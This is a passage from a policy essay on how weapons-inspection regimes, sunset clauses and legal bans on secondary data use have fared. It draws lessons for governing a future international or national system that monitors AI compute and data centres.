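As remedies, a UN panel under the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim recommended that the UN employ more of the inspectors itself and buy monitoring technology independently (Amorim, 1999, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*). The panel said that governments could give intelligence to the inspectors, but that the relationship should be "one-way only", and that nobody should use the monitoring for purposes the Security Council had not set. The new inspectorate, UNMOVIC, put its staff on UN contracts and adopted the one-way rule (Rice, 2000, *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan*).

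The Institute for Science and International Security thought the one-way rule was shortsighted. If inspectors never tell a government whether its tips were right, the government can't correct its sources or send better tips. The institute also wanted states to be able to use inspectors' findings to prosecute companies that had broken export laws. An AI inspectorate would probably face the same request the first time it found smuggled chips. Such prosecutions would use inspection data for policing, so even though many people would welcome them, a treaty should specify in advance whether they are allowed.

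The permanent nuclear and chemical inspectorates have more detailed rules. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, from the early 1970s, requires the agency to request only the minimum information it needs. The agency must not pass what it learns to other states, though it may give its governing board specific information that the board needs. If a state considers a design document especially sensitive, it can keep the document on its own premises and let inspectors read it there. It can also reject individual inspectors.

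The Additional Protocol of 1997 gave inspectors access to more places and balanced this with "managed access". This lets a state arrange a visit in a way that protects commercial secrets or knowledge that would help someone build a bomb, as long as the inspectors can still do their job.

The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly lets inspectors see only what the treaty requires. In a challenge inspection, which one member state can demand of another at short notice, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals relevant to the treaty. The inspectors' instruments have a "blinded" mode, in which software compares a sample with a library of those chemicals and reports only the matches. A drug company can thus show that it is not making nerve gas while keeping the recipe for a new medicine secret.

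Such rules don't stop outside spies from trying to steal what inspectors collect. In April 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers who had parked beside the chemical weapons inspectorate's headquarters in The Hague with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. Collecting less is the best protection against that kind of theft.

### Iran's accusations in 2025

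The IAEA's rules did not prevent a bitter dispute with Iran over design information. On 14 May 2025 inspectors finished a visit to Fordow, an underground uranium enrichment plant, and took some pages of design information to Vienna that they should have left at the site. The agency returned the pages on 26 May and apologised for the oversight. Iran called the removal a breach of its safeguards agreement and rejected the two inspectors involved. The agency replied in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that the pages described some of the interior but contained nothing that compromised the plant's security, and that there was no breach of confidentiality.

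American aircraft bombed Fordow five weeks after the pages left the plant. No public evidence suggests that the pages helped the attack, but the timing shows why a state might worry about even a few pages leaving a facility.

According to Shafaq News' *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (2025), an adviser to the speaker of Iran's parliament made a much more serious charge, that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists. Israel had killed several such scientists that June. Nobody has publicly established that the names came from the agency. In its September report, the agency answered the complaint about the Fordow pages but did not mention this one. Grossi had himself accused Iran in June of secretly obtaining confidential agency documents some years earlier, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran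 of breaching trust* (2025).

The accusations were only one reason for the loss of access. The agency stopped inspecting when Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, and withdrew its staff for their safety. Iran then suspended cooperation by law on 2 July. Its president blamed Grossi's "destructive" conduct (AFP, *Iran lashes out at IAEA chief's conduct*, 2025). Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power plant that August, but in November 2026, after a second war, they still could not visit the sites bombed in June 2025 (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, 2026). Under its own standard, the agency should check highly enriched uranium every month.

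An inspectorate can't easily prove that it didn't leak something. It could at least narrow the dispute by keeping a tamper-evident log of who opened each file and letting an outside auditor check it.

AI inspectors would also hold information useful to an attacker, since a register of large data centres, with their addresses and power supplies, could serve as a list of targets. Barnett and Scher describe a future in which countries could slow each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. Such threats work only if each country can see what the others are doing. A government that feared these attacks would have good reason to refuse inspectors a floor plan.

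### When members agree to a new use

States have also openly approved secondary uses of inspection data. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests has never come into force, but a preparatory commission of the states that signed it runs more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories. The stations detect explosions underground, in the oceans and in the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles. The data go to the member states.

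In December 2004 a tsunami killed about 230,000 people around the Indian Ocean. The network had recorded the earthquake that caused it, but had no arrangement for sending data to tsunami warning centres in real time. The member states allowed a trial in 2005 and approved a permanent service in November 2006. To take part, a centre must be recognised by UNESCO and sign an agreement with the commission. Warning centres in more than a dozen countries now receive the data.

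After the accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011, the stations tracked radioactive particles as they spread around the northern hemisphere. At first the commission's staff could share the readings only with member states, but those states soon agreed to share them with the IAEA and the World Health Organization too. In 2012 the commission joined the committee through which international organisations prepare for nuclear emergencies.

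These were new purposes and new users, but they don't fit Koops's definition of function creep, because the members recognised the change and decided on it together. The decision was also easy, because readings from the seabed and the air reveal almost nothing about individuals, and tsunami warnings are uncontroversial. Governments can be less willing to share data that embarrass them. After a deadly explosion during a Russian missile test in August 2019, several Russian stations stopped transmitting for a time. Russia pointed out that sending the data was voluntary.

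An AI inspectorate could copy the procedure, with a vote of the members, a trial, named recipients and written terms. The same procedure would be much harder to justify for customer records, because the customers would have no vote.

### What is different about a data centre

An inspector who opened every cabinet in a centrifuge hall would learn about uranium, machinery and a few employees. An equally thorough inspection of a data centre could expose hospital records, company emails and the private conversations of millions of people. Managed access works because the host wants to protect its own secrets. A data centre's customers aren't there to protect their data, and the host government may be as curious about that data as the inspectors are. A host could also use its customers' privacy as an excuse to hide a forbidden training run.

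Some of the chemical inspectors' methods, such as letting a factory log off its computers during a visit, would fail in a data centre because the computers are what the inspectors would be there to check.

Inspectors can still track quantities. The IAEA watches for the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which for highly enriched uranium is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The equivalent for AI might be chip-hours, the number of chips a customer uses multiplied by the hours they run. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. A training run at the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order would take about 70 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, while a student who rents one chip for a weekend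 uses 48. A limit near that threshold would therefore keep almost everyone out of the inspectors' files, although a developer could stay below it by splitting its work among several cloud companies.

Several other safeguards would also work well for AI monitoring. An AI inspectorate could employ its own staff and buy its own equipment, as the Amorim panel recommended after UNSCOM. It could read sensitive documents on site without removing them, and use instruments that report only whether a facility has broken a rule. Ansari also recommends the IAEA's standard for equipment, which is to make tampering detectable rather than impossible.

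An AI inspectorate would share the legal immunity of weapons inspectorates only if it were an international body. The archives of the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate are inviolable under international agreements, so police can't obtain an inspector's notes with an ordinary warrant. A national AI inspectorate would have no such protection unless a statute overrode general police powers, as a Singaporean statute eventually did for contact-tracing data.

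## Whether expiry dates have ended emergency powers

A parliament that fears an AI catastrophe but distrusts the government can approve monitoring for three years and promise to review it then. Legislatures in the United States, Britain, Canada and France have approved temporary powers in this way many times since the 1970s, usually after a terrorist attack. Some of the powers ended on time, but more lasted past their first expiry date. One American surveillance programme has kept running since June 2026 even though the law authorising it has expired.

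### How a sunset clause changes the default

An ordinary law stays in force until the legislature votes to repeal it, while a law with a sunset clause expires unless the legislature votes to renew it. Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, describes this as exchanging a presumption of continuance for one of discontinuance. The difference matters because legislatures often do nothing, especially about national security, where members fear being blamed if something goes wrong.

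In the United States, an expiry clause also changes how many votes each side needs. Presidents usually veto bills that limit their own powers, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. To stop a renewal, opponents need only 218 representatives, or 41 senators willing to block a vote. A president can't veto an expiry, so if Congress passes a renewal with new limits, the president has to accept them or lose the power.

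Lauenroth illustrates this with the 2001 and 2002 authorisations for military force, neither of which had an expiry date. Congress aimed the first at the people responsible for the 11 September attacks, but presidents have invoked it nearly forty times, for operations in countries from Niger to Yemen. In 2020 the Senate voted 55 to 45 and the House 227 to 186 to stop the president from using the second, which concerned Iraq, against Iran, but Trump vetoed the measure. In 2021 the House voted 268 to 161 to repeal the Iraq authorisation, but the Senate never voted. If the law had had an expiry date, the same House majority would have ended it by refusing to renew it.

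Members might have voted differently if their votes had carried that consequence, so the comparison is only suggestive. Congress did repeal the Iraq authorisation, which had no sunset clause, but only in December 2025, 23 years after passing it.

### Whether sunsets restrain or entrench

Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, argued that these clauses have the opposite of their intended effect. The argument runs roughly as follows:

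1. After an attack, legislators who think a bill goes too far accept it because it will expire. The clause therefore helps an excessive bill to pass.
2. They expect to correct it later, when the atmosphere of crisis has gone. But the world often doesn't change in the ways they assumed.
3. The president has an outsized role in counter-terrorism policy, which makes a serious review less likely.
4. Congress renews the power, so a mistake that legislators accepted as temporary becomes entrenched.

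Lauenroth replies that Berman has mistaken a correlation for a cause. Frightened legislators overreact whether or not a law will expire, as the permanent 2001 authorisation shows. They may add a sunset clause because they suspect they are overreacting. Lauenroth also thinks the reviews are worth having. As Section 702, a foreign-intelligence law, approached its expiry date in 2023, the government declassified an unprecedented number of documents about it, including court opinions and assessments of how officials searched the data. The national-security law site Lawfare published 27 articles with "Section 702" in the title that year, compared with five in 2018.

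Congress also attached new privacy rules to the renewals of January 2018 and April 2024. Both bills passed each chamber with 61 to 66 per cent of the vote, just short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Lauenroth infers that the new rules might have failed as a separate bill. This inference assumes the president would have vetoed them, which is doubtful for 2024, since the Biden administration supported the bill containing them.

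The reply to Berman's first step is incomplete, because one permanent overreaction shows that Congress can go too far without a sunset clause, but not how many extra votes a sunset clause attracts. The history of the PATRIOT Act suggests that it attracts some. Dick Armey, the Republican majority leader in the House, insisted on an expiry date in 2001 over the Bush administration's objections, and the bill then passed easily. Berman and Lauenroth could both be right if a sunset clause makes a bad law easier to pass and also easier to improve. Which effect is larger depends on what happens when the expiry date arrives.

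### The PATRIOT Act and the bulk phone records

Sixteen of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006 and set a new expiry date for the other two. One allowed wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone, and the other, Section 215, let the FBI demand business records relevant to a national-security investigation. Congress set the same expiry date for a third power, which allowed surveillance of a suspected foreign terrorist acting alone.

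A simple count of the results of this first review supports Berman's view. But the renewal also required audits by the Justice Department's inspector general and yearly statistics on delayed-notice warrants. One of the audits uncovered the misuse of FBI powers that Sanchez later cited against defenders of the NSA.

A sunset clause can force a vote, but legislators may not know what they are voting on. Congress mostly didn't know what it was renewing when it extended Section 215 several times in 2010 and 2011. The NSA had been collecting Americans' phone records in bulk since October 2001, at first on the president's authority alone. In May 2006, two months after the renewal, the secret surveillance court approved the programme under Section 215. Phone companies supplied daily lists of nearly every call, with the numbers, time and duration but not the conversation, and the NSA kept them for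 five years. The executive branch had prepared a classified description of the programme for members of Congress to read, but in 2011 the House intelligence committee did not pass it on to the rest of the House.

The next expiry date, 1 June 2015, fell two years after Snowden's leaks. This time the clause worked much as Lauenroth says it should. A federal oversight board had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation, and in May an appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorised the programme. The Senate's majority leader, Mitch McConnell, still wanted to renew the law unchanged but didn't have the votes, and the three powers lapsed. A day later Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which restored them but banned bulk collection. Phone companies would keep the records, and the NSA would have to request those connected to a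 particular number.

The NSA stopped using even the narrower system in early 2019, after repeatedly receiving records it was not entitled to. The system had cost about $100 million over four years and had twice given the FBI information it didn't already have.

The three powers lapsed again on 15 March 2020. Both chambers passed versions of a renewal, but Trump, angry about the FBI's surveillance of his former campaign adviser Carter Page, threatened a veto. The House then dropped the bill, and Congress has not restored the powers. The FBI could still use them in investigations that had begun before the lapse, and it regained an older, narrower power to demand records from businesses such as hotels and car-hire firms.

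### Section 702

Section 702 lets American intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners outside the United States without a separate court order for each person. The programme is much larger than anything that expired in 2020. HPSCI Minority's *One-Page Fact Sheet* (2026), a supportive summary by Democrats on the House intelligence committee, credits it with contributing to 63 per cent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing. The agencies had 349,823 targets in 2025.

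When a target writes to an American, the agencies also collect the American's words, and the FBI can search the database for that American by name. This is how a foreign-intelligence programme came into domestic use. In an opinion released in May 2023, the surveillance court described improper FBI searches for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign and 133 people arrested in connection with the protests after George Floyd's murder. In February 2025 a federal district court became the first to rule that such searches generally need a warrant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. The case went to appeal.

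Every renewal has set a new expiry date, and Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* notes that renewals have generally been the vehicle for changing the law:

- December 2012: five years, with no major changes.
- January 2018: six years, with new rules on searches and reporting.
- December 2023: four months. The extension was on page 2,353 of a defence bill, as the journalist Singh reported.
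- April 2024: two years, with tighter rules for the FBI and some wider powers.
- Spring 2026: two short extensions. The first lasted ten days and followed a late-night stand-off over warrants, according to Guariglia (2026), in *Keep Pushing*.

The FBI has searched for Americans less often since 2022. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives the bureau's own figures, which fell from 119,383 searches in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The 2025 figure was 94 per cent lower than in 2022 but 34 per cent higher than in 2024. The intelligence director's office said that it had "slightly increased".

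The sunset clause probably contributed to the fall in FBI searches for Americans. The 2024 renewal required a supervisor or lawyer to approve each of these searches, and banned nearly all searches for evidence of ordinary crime. But the number of searches had already halved before the renewal passed, after criticism from the court led the FBI to change its software and internal rules. The FBI then presented those changes to Congress as a reason to renew the law. The approaching expiry date gave it a motive to behave well, but nobody can separate the effect of that motive from the effect of the court's pressure.

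The same renewal widened the programme. It let the agencies collect intelligence on international drug trafficking and search the database when vetting foreigners who wanted to travel to the United States. It also extended the duty to cooperate to more businesses with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, a change reportedly aimed at data centres. Lauenroth concentrates on the new protections, but officials can also use a renewal to ask for wider powers. If an AI monitoring law came up for renewal every few years, the police could request access each time.

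Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, for reasons that had little to do with the merits of surveillance. Democratic support collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing-finance official, to run the intelligence director's office temporarily, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). Trump also linked an extension to an election bill, according to ASA's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash* (2026). The day before the deadline, ABC News' *House fails to pass short-term extension of FISA* (2026) reported that a last attempt to extend it had failed.

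Collection continued the next morning. The surveillance court approves the programme for a year at a time, and under a transition clause any existing order "shall continue in effect" until its own expiry date. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) confirms the clause and reports, citing lawmakers and their aides, that the court gave a one-year approval in March 2026. The order is classified. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) dates the approval to 17 March, and Sledge gives 17 March 2027 as the last day of collection.

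Companies can't use the lapse to stop complying. Yahoo tried something similar in 2008, in the gap between an earlier temporary law and Section 702, and the court ordered it to comply. The Brennan Center, which wants a warrant requirement, says that a company refusing today would face fines of at least $250,000 a day. It stressed this because supporters of a quick renewal were warning that surveillance would "go dark" in June. A sunset clause pushes an executive to accept limits only if losing the power would hurt, and the transition clause postponed that loss for nine months.

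In early December 2026 Section 702 was still expired and its surveillance programme was still running. The heads of the intelligence community, the Justice Department and the CIA had asked Congress in November to restore the law. Two leading Democrats on intelligence, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, wanted it restored before January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, described a plan to put the renewal in the annual defence bill, even though the incoming majority would probably reform the programme. Congressional leaders had agreed to use the same bill for the Chip Security Act. Twenty-seven groups objected in a letter, according to Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026). As of 4 December, Congress had not publicly settled whether the bill would include Section 702.

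Attaching a renewal of emergency powers to the defence bill makes the renewal hard to oppose, because a member who votes against the bill also votes against soldiers' pay. This largely restores the presumption that the powers will continue, which the sunset clause was supposed to remove.

If Congress does nothing by March, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would hardly be practical for 350,000 people. Two senior Republican senators have therefore asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, authorising surveillance to fill the gap. So even if the current authority expired completely, some of the programme might continue on a legal basis that Congress controls less.

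### Britain, Canada and France

In November 1974, IRA bombs killed 21 people in two Birmingham pubs. Eight days later, Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, which let the police hold suspects for up to a week without charge and let ministers expel people from Great Britain. The act was due to expire after six months, but Parliament kept renewing it and passed new versions in 1976, 1984 and 1989. The 1984 version extended the arrest power to cover international as well as Irish terrorism. Lord Jellicoe, who reviewed the act in 1983, recommended removing the word "temporary" from the title, but Parliament kept it. The Terrorism Act 2000 replaced these acts with a permanent law.

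The renewals did some good. They led to regular outside reviews, and the government let the power to expel people lapse in 1998, as the conflict in Northern Ireland was ending. But Roy Jenkins, the home secretary who introduced the act, later wrote that he would have been horrified to learn it would still be law nearly two decades on.

In Canada, two emergency powers expired because parliament refused to renew them. After the attacks of 2001, it had let the police arrest people to prevent terrorism and let judges compel witnesses to testify before any charge, both for five years. The police never made a preventive arrest, and no compelled hearing took place. In February 2007 Stephen Harper's minority government asked for three more years and lost by 159 votes to 124, with the Liberals, who had created the powers, voting against the extension.

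The powers came back in April 2013. A bill to revive them had been moving slowly through parliament, and the House of Commons passed it nine days after the Boston Marathon bombing. Two years later parliament lowered the threshold for preventive arrest. But the lapse meant nobody in Canada was subject to these powers for six years, and officials had to win a new debate to get them back.

France declared a state of emergency on the night of the Paris terrorist attacks of November 2015. The emergency let the police search homes and confine people to their towns without a judge's prior approval. Within weeks, officials used it to put 24 climate activists under house arrest during the Paris climate summit. Parliament extended the emergency six times and ended it on 1 November 2017. Just before it ended, Parliament put weaker versions of the main powers into ordinary law, including searches that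 need a judge's permission. Those versions were also temporary at first, but Parliament made them permanent in July 2021.

The French trials of algorithmic surveillance are probably the closest precedent for workload monitoring. A law of July 2015 allowed the intelligence services to run software on telephone and internet networks to look for patterns of connections that suggest terrorism, without reading the messages. The trial was due to end in 2018, but the first algorithm went into use only in October 2017, so there was little to evaluate by the deadline. Parliament extended the trial twice, and in July 2021 it made the method permanent and allowed the software to analyse web addresses as well. In 2024 it also allowed the services to use the method to detect foreign interference, on a trial basis until 2028.

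For the 2024 Olympics, France also allowed software that scans security camera feeds for events such as abandoned bags and crowd surges. The trial excluded facial recognition and was to end in March 2025. The government tried to extend it to 2027 through a law on transport security. The Constitutional Council struck out the extension because it was unrelated to the original bill, and the government then tried again in a bill for the 2030 Winter Games. Once a government has paid for a trial's equipment, contracts and trained staff, it has a reason to ask for more time.

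### Pandemic laws and national emergencies

Most of the emergency laws that ended date from the Covid-19 pandemic. Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 had a two-year limit, and most of its remaining temporary powers expired on 25 March 2022. Germany's parliament let its declaration of a national epidemic lapse in November 2021, although it had already moved some powers into another law. France ended its special health regime on 1 August 2022. In the United States, Congress voted to end the national Covid emergency in April 2023, and President Biden signed the resolution a month before he had planned to end the emergency himself.

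Other American national emergencies have a far worse record of ending. In the 1970s a Senate committee found that four were still in force, the oldest being Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended the powers based on them and made every new emergency expire after a year unless the president renewed it.

The sunset clause in the US National Emergencies Act wrongly puts the burden on Congress. A president can renew an emergency by publishing a notice, but Congress needs a veto-proof majority to end one. In 2019, both chambers voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared to build a border wall, and he vetoed the resolution. Roughly fifty emergencies are in force. Presidents have renewed the one concerning Iran, declared during the 1979 hostage crisis, more than forty times.

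Frequent expiry dates help only if each renewal is a real decision. Suppose that every renewal had an independent 10 per cent chance of failing. A power that came up for renewal every five years would have a 66 per cent chance of surviving four renewals over twenty years, while one that came up every year would have only a 12 per cent chance. The Iran emergency has lasted well over twenty years despite needing yearly renewal, because the yearly notice has become a formality.

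Two pieces of AI oversight have relied on emergencies of this kind. Trump's 2021 order on identifying foreign cloud customers rests on a cyberattack emergency that President Obama declared in 2015 and that presidents have renewed every year since. The law behind export controls expired in August 2001, and President Bush kept the rules in force by declaring an emergency. The rules relied on emergency powers for 17 years, until Congress passed the permanent statute that now authorizes the chip controls.

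### What the real endings had in common

The table gives the main result for each power. "Narrowed" means that the legislature kept the power with tighter limits.

| Power | Outcome | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| 14 PATRIOT Act provisions (2001) | Made permanent, 2006 | All of them, with more reporting |
| Section 215 and two related powers | Renewed, narrowed in 2015, ended in 2020 | Use in existing investigations |
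| Section 702 (2008) | Renewed unchanged in 2012, then with new limits and some wider powers; lapsed in 2026 | Collection until March 2027 |
| Britain's terrorism act (1974) | Renewed, then made permanent in 2000 | Most powers; expulsion had lapsed |
| Canada's preventive arrest and compelled hearings (2001) | Lapsed in 2007, revived in 2013 | Nothing in between |
| French state of emergency (2015) | Ended in 2017 | Narrowed versions, permanent since 2021 |
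| French network algorithms (2015) | Made permanent, 2021 | The software, with wider uses |
| UK Coronavirus Act (2020) | Ended, mostly in 2022 | A few provisions |
| French health regime (2020) | Ended, 2022 | Ordinary health law |
| US Covid emergency (2020) | Ended, 2023 | Ordinary health law |
| US emergency over Iran (1979) | Renewed unchanged every year | Everything |

These are well-known cases rather than a fair sample, so the proportions mean little. In nearly all the cases where a power ended, the executive had stopped fighting for it by the time it expired. The NSA had already abandoned the phone-records system when Section 215 lapsed in 2020, and the president was threatening to veto a renewal. The governments that let their pandemic laws expire had been lifting restrictions for months. Canada is the exception. Harper wanted to keep the powers, but he led a minority government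 and could not point to any use of them.

The pandemic powers also imposed hardships that the public could not ignore. Lockdowns closed businesses and kept families apart, and anyone could see from the hospital figures that the danger was receding. The powers that survived, such as the French algorithms and Section 702, were easy for the public to live with, mostly invisible, and useful to an agency that wanted to keep them.

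AI monitoring would look much more like the second group. Metering chips would not force restaurants to close. There may also be no clear sign that the danger is passing, as there is when hospital wards empty, because the danger from AI could grow for as long as the technology improves. If it did, an official could truthfully tell legislators at every renewal that the risk was greater than last time.

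### What expiry leaves behind

In the American cases, the means of surveillance remained after the legal authority lapsed. When the NSA's bulk collection ended in November 2015, technical staff kept access to the old phone records for three more months to check that the new system worked. The agency kept the archive longer because it was evidence in lawsuits. The phone companies kept storing call records for their own purposes. After Section 702 lapsed, the companies' connections to the agencies stayed in use, and the messages already collected stayed in the databases.

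Canada's powers lapsed more completely because they consisted of permission to arrest and question people, and the capability ended with that permission. Singapore's contact-tracing system left little behind because its law required the data to be deleted.

Suppose an AI monitoring law expires at the end of 2030, and that December the regulator orders data centres to report their workloads for a year. If the law has a transition clause like Section 702's, the reports continue until December 2031. The meters and the staff who can read them would still be in place in 2032, and after a frightening incident a legislature could restore the authority in a day. Drafters could prevent the extra year of reports by making every order end with the law. The leftover equipment is a harder problem, because supporters of building early want equipment that is idle but working.

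A sunset clause appeals to them as a way to keep the system idle. The authority to read the meters could expire every few months unless the legislature declared an emergency, while the hardware stayed in place. Quietly extending the system to policing would then be harder, since each use would need a new public decision. A sunset clause would not address Sanchez's objection to cameras in the home.

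Berman doubted that legislators would be better able to judge at the expiry date than when they first voted. With a standby system, they would have even less to go on if no emergency had occurred. The agency might then cite the system's secondary uses as the reason to renew it. Legislators could counter this by requiring the figures on those uses several months before the vote, and by voting on renewal in a separate bill.

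Engineers could also give the equipment its own expiry date. A meter signs its readings with a digital certificate, which could expire on the same day as the law, so that nobody could prove later readings were genuine. A missed renewal would lock a flexHEG chip, but for a meter it would stop only the monitoring. A government could still order new certificates. The old meters might also keep producing unsigned readings that are good enough for a detective, so the method would work best if the meters stopped recording too.

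## Which legal limits held

Besides sunset clauses, which limit how long officials may monitor, legislatures have restricted what officials may do while monitoring continues. They have banned secondary uses, required outside approval for each use, and ordered agencies to delete data. Courts have struck down programmes that exceeded legal limits. Compliance is weak evidence that a law works if nobody wanted the data, so the most useful cases are those in which police, ministers or an army asked for the data.

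### Germany's motorway toll

Germany charges lorries for using its motorways. The toll system records each lorry's number plate and route, with the time and place of payment, and cameras photograph passing vehicles. Police could use these records to trace a driver's movements, so the 2002 toll law restricted the records to toll purposes.

That wording didn't stop a local court in Gummersbach from ordering the seizure of toll data in August 2003, more than a year before the toll started, in a case about a stolen container lorry. According to *Zulässigkeit der Verwendung von Daten aus dem Maut-System zur Strafverfolgung* (2005), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the court read the restriction narrowly, in light of the general rules on telecommunications data. The federal data protection commissioner suggested a clarification, and in 2004 parliament added that nobody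 may transmit, use or seize the data "under other legal provisions". This addition overrides the code of criminal procedure, much as Singapore's 2021 law did for contact-tracing data.

Several killings then led to calls to relax the new wording. In 2005 a driver killed someone with a lorry, and the interior minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, wanted to give detectives access to the toll data. The police union, the Gewerkschaft der Polizei, supported him in *Freiberg* (2005). Parliament's research service thought the ban was constitutional in that case because the police had other ways to investigate, but it saw a possible problem if toll data were ever the only way to solve a murder. Calls for access grew again after the murder of a schoolgirl from Kassel in 2006. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht* (2007) records the government confirming in April that the interior ministry was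 drafting a bill to loosen the ban, but the bill never became law.

German police had their strongest argument for access to toll records in 2017, when they were looking for a man who had killed a jogger in Endingen, in south-west Germany, and a student in Kufstein, Austria. German law would have barred them from using German toll records, but Austria gave them more than 50,000 of its own. The murder weapon in Kufstein came from a particular make of lorry, so detectives contacted haulage firms in the area, and one firm led them to a driver whose DNA matched, according to stol.it's *3 Jahre nach Mord in Kufstein*.

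Ministers in Baden-Württemberg, the state where the jogger died, called for access to toll data in serious cases. DW's *Traceable on the autobahn?* (2017) reports that Herbert Mertin, the justice minister of Rhineland-Palatinate, objected that this would break a promise to citizens. Baden-Württemberg's data protection commissioner pointed out that parliament had adopted the ban only after the federal government expressly assured it that the police would not use the data (LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Für eine offene und sachliche Debatte zum Datenschutz* (2017)). In North Rhine-Westphalia, the justice minister told the state parliament that no change was planned, then called for one eight days later. When a member asked what action the government would take, it answered "None", according to Landtag Nordrhein-Westfalen's *Maut-Daten zur Strafverfolgung* (2017).

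The ban is still in force. Bundesgesetzblatt's *Viertes Gesetz zur Änderung mautrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2025) lets toll inspectors collect more position data but does not change the ban. The latest pressure comes from the hauliers' association, which wants officials to use toll data to catch foreign lorries that carry too many domestic loads (BGL's *Schließung des Fianzierungskreislaufs Straße* (2026)).

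This is good evidence that a ban can prevent secondary use. Demand for the data was strong and repeated, and no police use since 2004 has become public. The ban's wording left judges little room for interpretation, and the state ministers who complained loudest had no power to change a federal law. The operator, Toll Collect, also had a clear rule to cite. Its *Data protection* states that investigators have no access, whatever their purpose, and adds that the company stores less than they would hope for.

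The ban may have left some serious crimes unsolved, and nobody has counted them. The ban protects only the toll data. In 2021 parliament let police use their own number-plate readers on public roads to look for suspects in serious cases. Drivers therefore gained less privacy than the toll law alone suggests, although the police had to argue for a separate power with its own limits.

### Australia's COVIDSafe law

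Australia launched COVIDSafe, a voluntary Bluetooth app for contact tracing, in April 2020. Less than three weeks later, parliament passed an act that restricted use of the data to contact tracing by health authorities and made misuse a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The act overrode any other law that would have allowed access. It also required the government to delete the central data once the health minister decided the app was no longer needed, and required the privacy commissioner to report every six months.

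The commissioner received no complaints or notices of data breaches. The minister ended the programme in August 2022, and an inspection confirmed that the health department had deleted everything in the central store (Falk 2022, *COVIDSafe Report May–November 2022*). The inspectors also found 20 medium privacy risks in how state health authorities handled the data, such as poor documentation. An earlier inspection, OAIC's *COVIDSafe Assessment 4*, found a high risk because nothing prevented officials from using registration data awaiting deletion.

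Intelligence agencies did collect some COVIDSafe data. iTnews' *COVIDSafe data 'incidentally' collected by intelligence agencies in first six months* explains that this could happen while they were carrying out a warrant for something else, and the act permitted it. Their inspector-general found no evidence that they had deliberately targeted, decrypted or used any of the data.

The commissioner concluded that the legal protections had "worked effectively" (OAIC (2022)). The contrast with Western Australia seems to support this, since police there lawfully obtained records from the state's check-in app until the state banned the practice. But a check-in record shows who entered a particular pub on a particular night, while COVIDSafe's contact data stayed encrypted on a phone until an infected user agreed to upload them. By mid-2021 the app had helped in just 779 cases, according to Information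 Age's *10m COVIDSafe app pings just 779 cases*.

Low demand could easily explain COVIDSafe's clean record. Singapore's police requested TraceTogether data once. If Australian police would also have made one request on average over COVIDSafe's life, there would have been about a 37 per cent chance of no requests even without the law. The deletion of the data is better evidence because an outside inspector checked it, although the health department didn't want to keep the data anyway.

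### The American census in wartime

The law governing the 1940 US census was about as strict as Germany's toll law. The Census Bureau could use people's answers only for statistics, and employees who disclosed them faced criminal penalties. President Franklin Roosevelt assured people in his census proclamation that they need not fear any disclosure about themselves.

After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau quickly produced counts of Japanese Americans by area. It then lent the army an expert and supplied figures for small districts, in some cities down to the block. The army used these figures to plan the removal of more than 110,000 people from the West Coast, most of them American citizens. The tables named nobody, so the bureau did not have to break the confidentiality rule.

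In March 1942 Congress also removed the rule for individual records. The Second War Powers Act let the commerce secretary give census information to any federal agency for use in the war. In August 1943 the bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, as the statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson reported in 2007.

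Nobody with the power to enforce the original promise wanted to. Congress had changed the law, and the bureau's director had told advisers in January 1942 that he would help the army find people it could not account for. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944) the Supreme Court upheld the army's order excluding Japanese Americans. A later director apologised in 2000 for the bureau's part in the internment. In this case the safeguard did not prevent or reverse the misuse, and historians exposed the worst of it more than 60 years after it happened.

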